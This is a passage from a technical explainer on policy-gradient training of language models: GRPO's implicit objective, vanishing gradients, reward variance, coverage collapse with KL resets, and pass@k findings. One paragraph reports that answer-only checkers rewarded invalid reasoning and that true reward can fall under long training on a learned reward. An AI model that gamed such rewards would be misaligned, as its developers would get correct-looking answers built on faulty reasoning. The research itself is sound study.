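*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) describes the standard version, which keeps PPO's clipping and subtracts a penalty for the KL divergence from a reference policy.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective. Suppose correct answers earn 1 and others 0, and let p be the probability of a correct answer to a prompt. In large groups, the expected update is

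∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p).

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive this and compare it with other methods. The last two columns of the table below give the weight each method puts on a small change in p.

| Method | Objective for one prompt | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 2 | 10 |
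| Supervised training on the model's correct answers | log p | 2 | 100 |

All three objectives have the same best policies when there is only one prompt, but their stationary points can differ when several prompts share parameters. Under GRPO's objective, a gain of one percentage point on a prompt with p = 0.01 can offset a loss of up to five points on a prompt with p = 0.5, compared with at most one point under REINFORCE's. A convergence theorem for GRPO therefore applies to an objective other than the average success rate. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to p itself.

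### When nearly all answers earn the same reward

Let V be the expected reward for a prompt and σ the standard deviation of the reward over the model's answers. With V as the baseline, the REINFORCE formula for the gradient is

∇V = E[ (r − V) ∇log π(y|x) ],

where y is an answer to prompt x and r its reward. If almost every likely answer earns the same reward, r − V is almost always close to zero, however poor that reward is.

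Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that for answers of n tokens

‖∇V‖ ≤ 6nγσ^(2/3),

where γ measures how strongly the parameters can affect the scores of the next token. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives an even smaller bound, γ√n σ, because each token's contribution to ∇log π averages to zero given the tokens before it.

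PPO has the same problem, because its first step on each batch uses the same gradient. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so prompts with little variation in reward still contribute little compared with the others.

Suppose the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p of one in a million. The shortfall is almost 1, and σ is about 0.001. The first bound is 0.06nγ and the second is 0.001γ√n. The true gradient is even smaller because it is proportional to p, not √p.

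If the correct answer has its own softmax score and there are many wrong answers, the slope of p with respect to that score is p(1 − p), which is about 10⁻⁶ when p starts near 10⁻⁶. With a step size of 1 and exact gradients, ascent on p takes about a million steps to reach p = 1/2. Ascent on log p takes about 15 steps because its slope is 1 − p. Supervised training on a correct answer uses the gradient of log p, but it requires someone to supply that answer.

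When the probability p of a correct answer is one in a million, only about one in 125,000 groups of eight sampled answers contains a correct one. In all the other groups, the rewards are identical, so GRPO makes no reward-based update. In the large-group limit, GRPO would multiply the gradient by 1/√p, which is 1,000 here. For groups of M answers and a very small p, however, Davis and Recht's formula gives a factor of only √(M − 1), or about 2.6 for eight answers.

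Using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base, Razin and colleagues found that three of the seven datasets in a text-generation benchmark contained many prompts whose rewards varied little and were poor on average. Reinforcement learning barely improved the rewards on these prompts, but a short stage of supervised training beforehand helped. On some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the prompts was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it achieved after supervised training on all of them.

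### Accurate rewards can teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, extend the result from a single gradient to training time. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to (average reward variance)^(−1/3), so a variance a thousand times smaller makes the lower bound ten times larger. The gradient cannot grow quickly because, as in the long chain, the higher derivatives are also small.

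A reward can therefore rank all answers correctly and still make training slow if it gives them nearly equal values. The study tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a high-quality reward model as the true reward. One training reward ranked every pair of answers correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. Learned reward models ranked only 59–66% of pairs of the model's own answers correctly but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. Training on the learned models raised the true reward faster than training on the perfectly accurate reward. In the first few epochs, training on a learned model could also work better than training directly on the true reward, which had a variance of 0.26.

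Even a global optimum is optimal only for the reward that the developers specified, so a convergence theorem cannot rule out failures that this reward misses. In the same study, with long training on a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall. A program that checks only final answers can also reward bad reasoning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, read a trained model's solutions to 25 school maths problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. For two of the problems, no solution with the right answer contained valid reasoning.

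### Coverage collapse

The best answer can also become rare during training, even if the base model finds it easily. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, from November 2026, proves this for a single prompt with exact gradients and a separate softmax score for each answer. Its measure of coverage, C, is the expected number of attempts needed to produce an optimal answer, averaged over prompts. For a small ε, the example is:

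| Answer | Reward | Probability under the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Second best | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 |
| About 1/ε bad answers | 0 | 1/2 in total |

At first, both good answers gain at the expense of the bad ones. The second-best answer gains faster because the model samples it more often, as in the earlier three-armed bandit. With so many bad answers, each one's score falls only slightly, so the good answers pull ahead mainly by raising their own scores. Meanwhile, the second-best answer's lead over the best one keeps growing.

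The theorem covers ε up to 1/64 and step sizes α up to 1/5. Before the policy comes within ε of the optimum and stays there, the best answer's probability falls below 7 exp(−1/(4√ε)), although the expected reward rises throughout this collapse. The number of steps is at least

exp(1/(4√ε)) / (630α√ε).

For ε = 0.0001 and α = 1/5, the best answer's probability falls below one in ten billion, and training takes at least 57 billion steps. For ε = 0.01, the same formula gives a lower bound of only about one step, so the theorem shows that training is slow only when high precision is required. By comparison, drawing 30 answers from the base model and keeping the best finds the optimal answer 99.6% of the time.

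A KL penalty for moving away from the base model does not prevent the collapse. The penalty's weight can be at most about 2.2ε if it is to allow a policy within ε of the optimum, and a weight that small cannot keep the best answer likely.

The proposed remedy is to reset the reference each round, maximising expected reward minus a strong KL penalty for moving away from the latest policy rather than the base model. If the penalty has weight 1/η, the exact solution multiplies each answer's probability by exp(ηr), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales. This is the natural policy gradient update for a single choice, so the best answer's probability never falls. After t rounds, the shortfall is at most log(C)/(ηt), where C is the base model's coverage.

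Real training solves each round only approximately, and the errors add up. With C = 6, η = 1 and a target shortfall of 0.01, the theorem requires 249 rounds, each within a KL divergence of about 6 × 10⁻⁹ of its exact solution. It then guarantees that, for at least 80% of prompts, optimal answers always keep at least half the probability they had under the base model.

The paper also proves that a simplified PPO with resets and no clipping can meet this tolerance when the scores and rewards are linear in fixed features. This takes on the order of C/ε³ gradient steps in total, ignoring logarithmic factors and the scale of the features and rewards. In this theory, clipping limits the number of samples needed but does not replace the penalty.

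A numerical example used 102 answers with rewards of 1, 0.8 and a hundred zeros. The best answer started with probability 1/16 and the second best with 1/3. With exact gradients and a step size of 1, the expected reward reached 0.99 after:

- 7,364 steps with a fixed reference;
- 2,911 steps with a reset every 100 steps;
- 520 steps with a reset every 10 steps.

This example involves no language model and no sampling noise.

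### New solutions or more frequent old ones

Experiments on language models test whether RLVR finds new solutions or mainly makes existing ones more likely. They usually measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Yue and colleagues compared base and trained models on maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with many attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters outperformed its trained version by about 9% with 128 attempts. The trained models' solutions were also within the range of what the base models produced. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR made the models find known solutions more efficiently but did not produce fundamentally new reasoning.

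*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) suggests that the other solutions are lost at their opening steps. Training on a number puzzle changed the likelihood of opening steps 11 to 16 times as much as that of later ones. The trained model could still complete the alternative solutions but rarely started them. Interventions aimed at the opening steps restored up to 38% of solution coverage without lowering pass@1.

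Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls for large k but dispute the conclusion. A success probability of p gives a pass@k of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so if a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, its pass@256 is almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can hardly raise it, but still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already produces most often. In their runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

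The trained model could solve some problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts, but there were more problems that only the base model could solve. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Such training can work only by making the failed answers less likely, since there are no correct ones to reinforce.

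A base model can fail a problem 256 times and still be able to solve it. If its chance of success is 0.001 per attempt, all 256 attempts fail 77% of the time. A softmax model gives every possible text a positive probability, so whether a solution counts as new depends on the number of attempts. On the measured problems, ordinary RLVR enabled the model to find some solutions that the base model had missed, but it stopped finding a larger number that the base model had found.

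Guidance from a teacher can change this balance. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher guided the model on problems near or beyond the limit of what it could solve, and reinforcement learning then consolidated the new solutions. In three model families, both pass@1 and pass@256 rose above the base model's. These gains did not come from the reward alone, because the teacher supplied correct answers that the model almost never sampled on its own.
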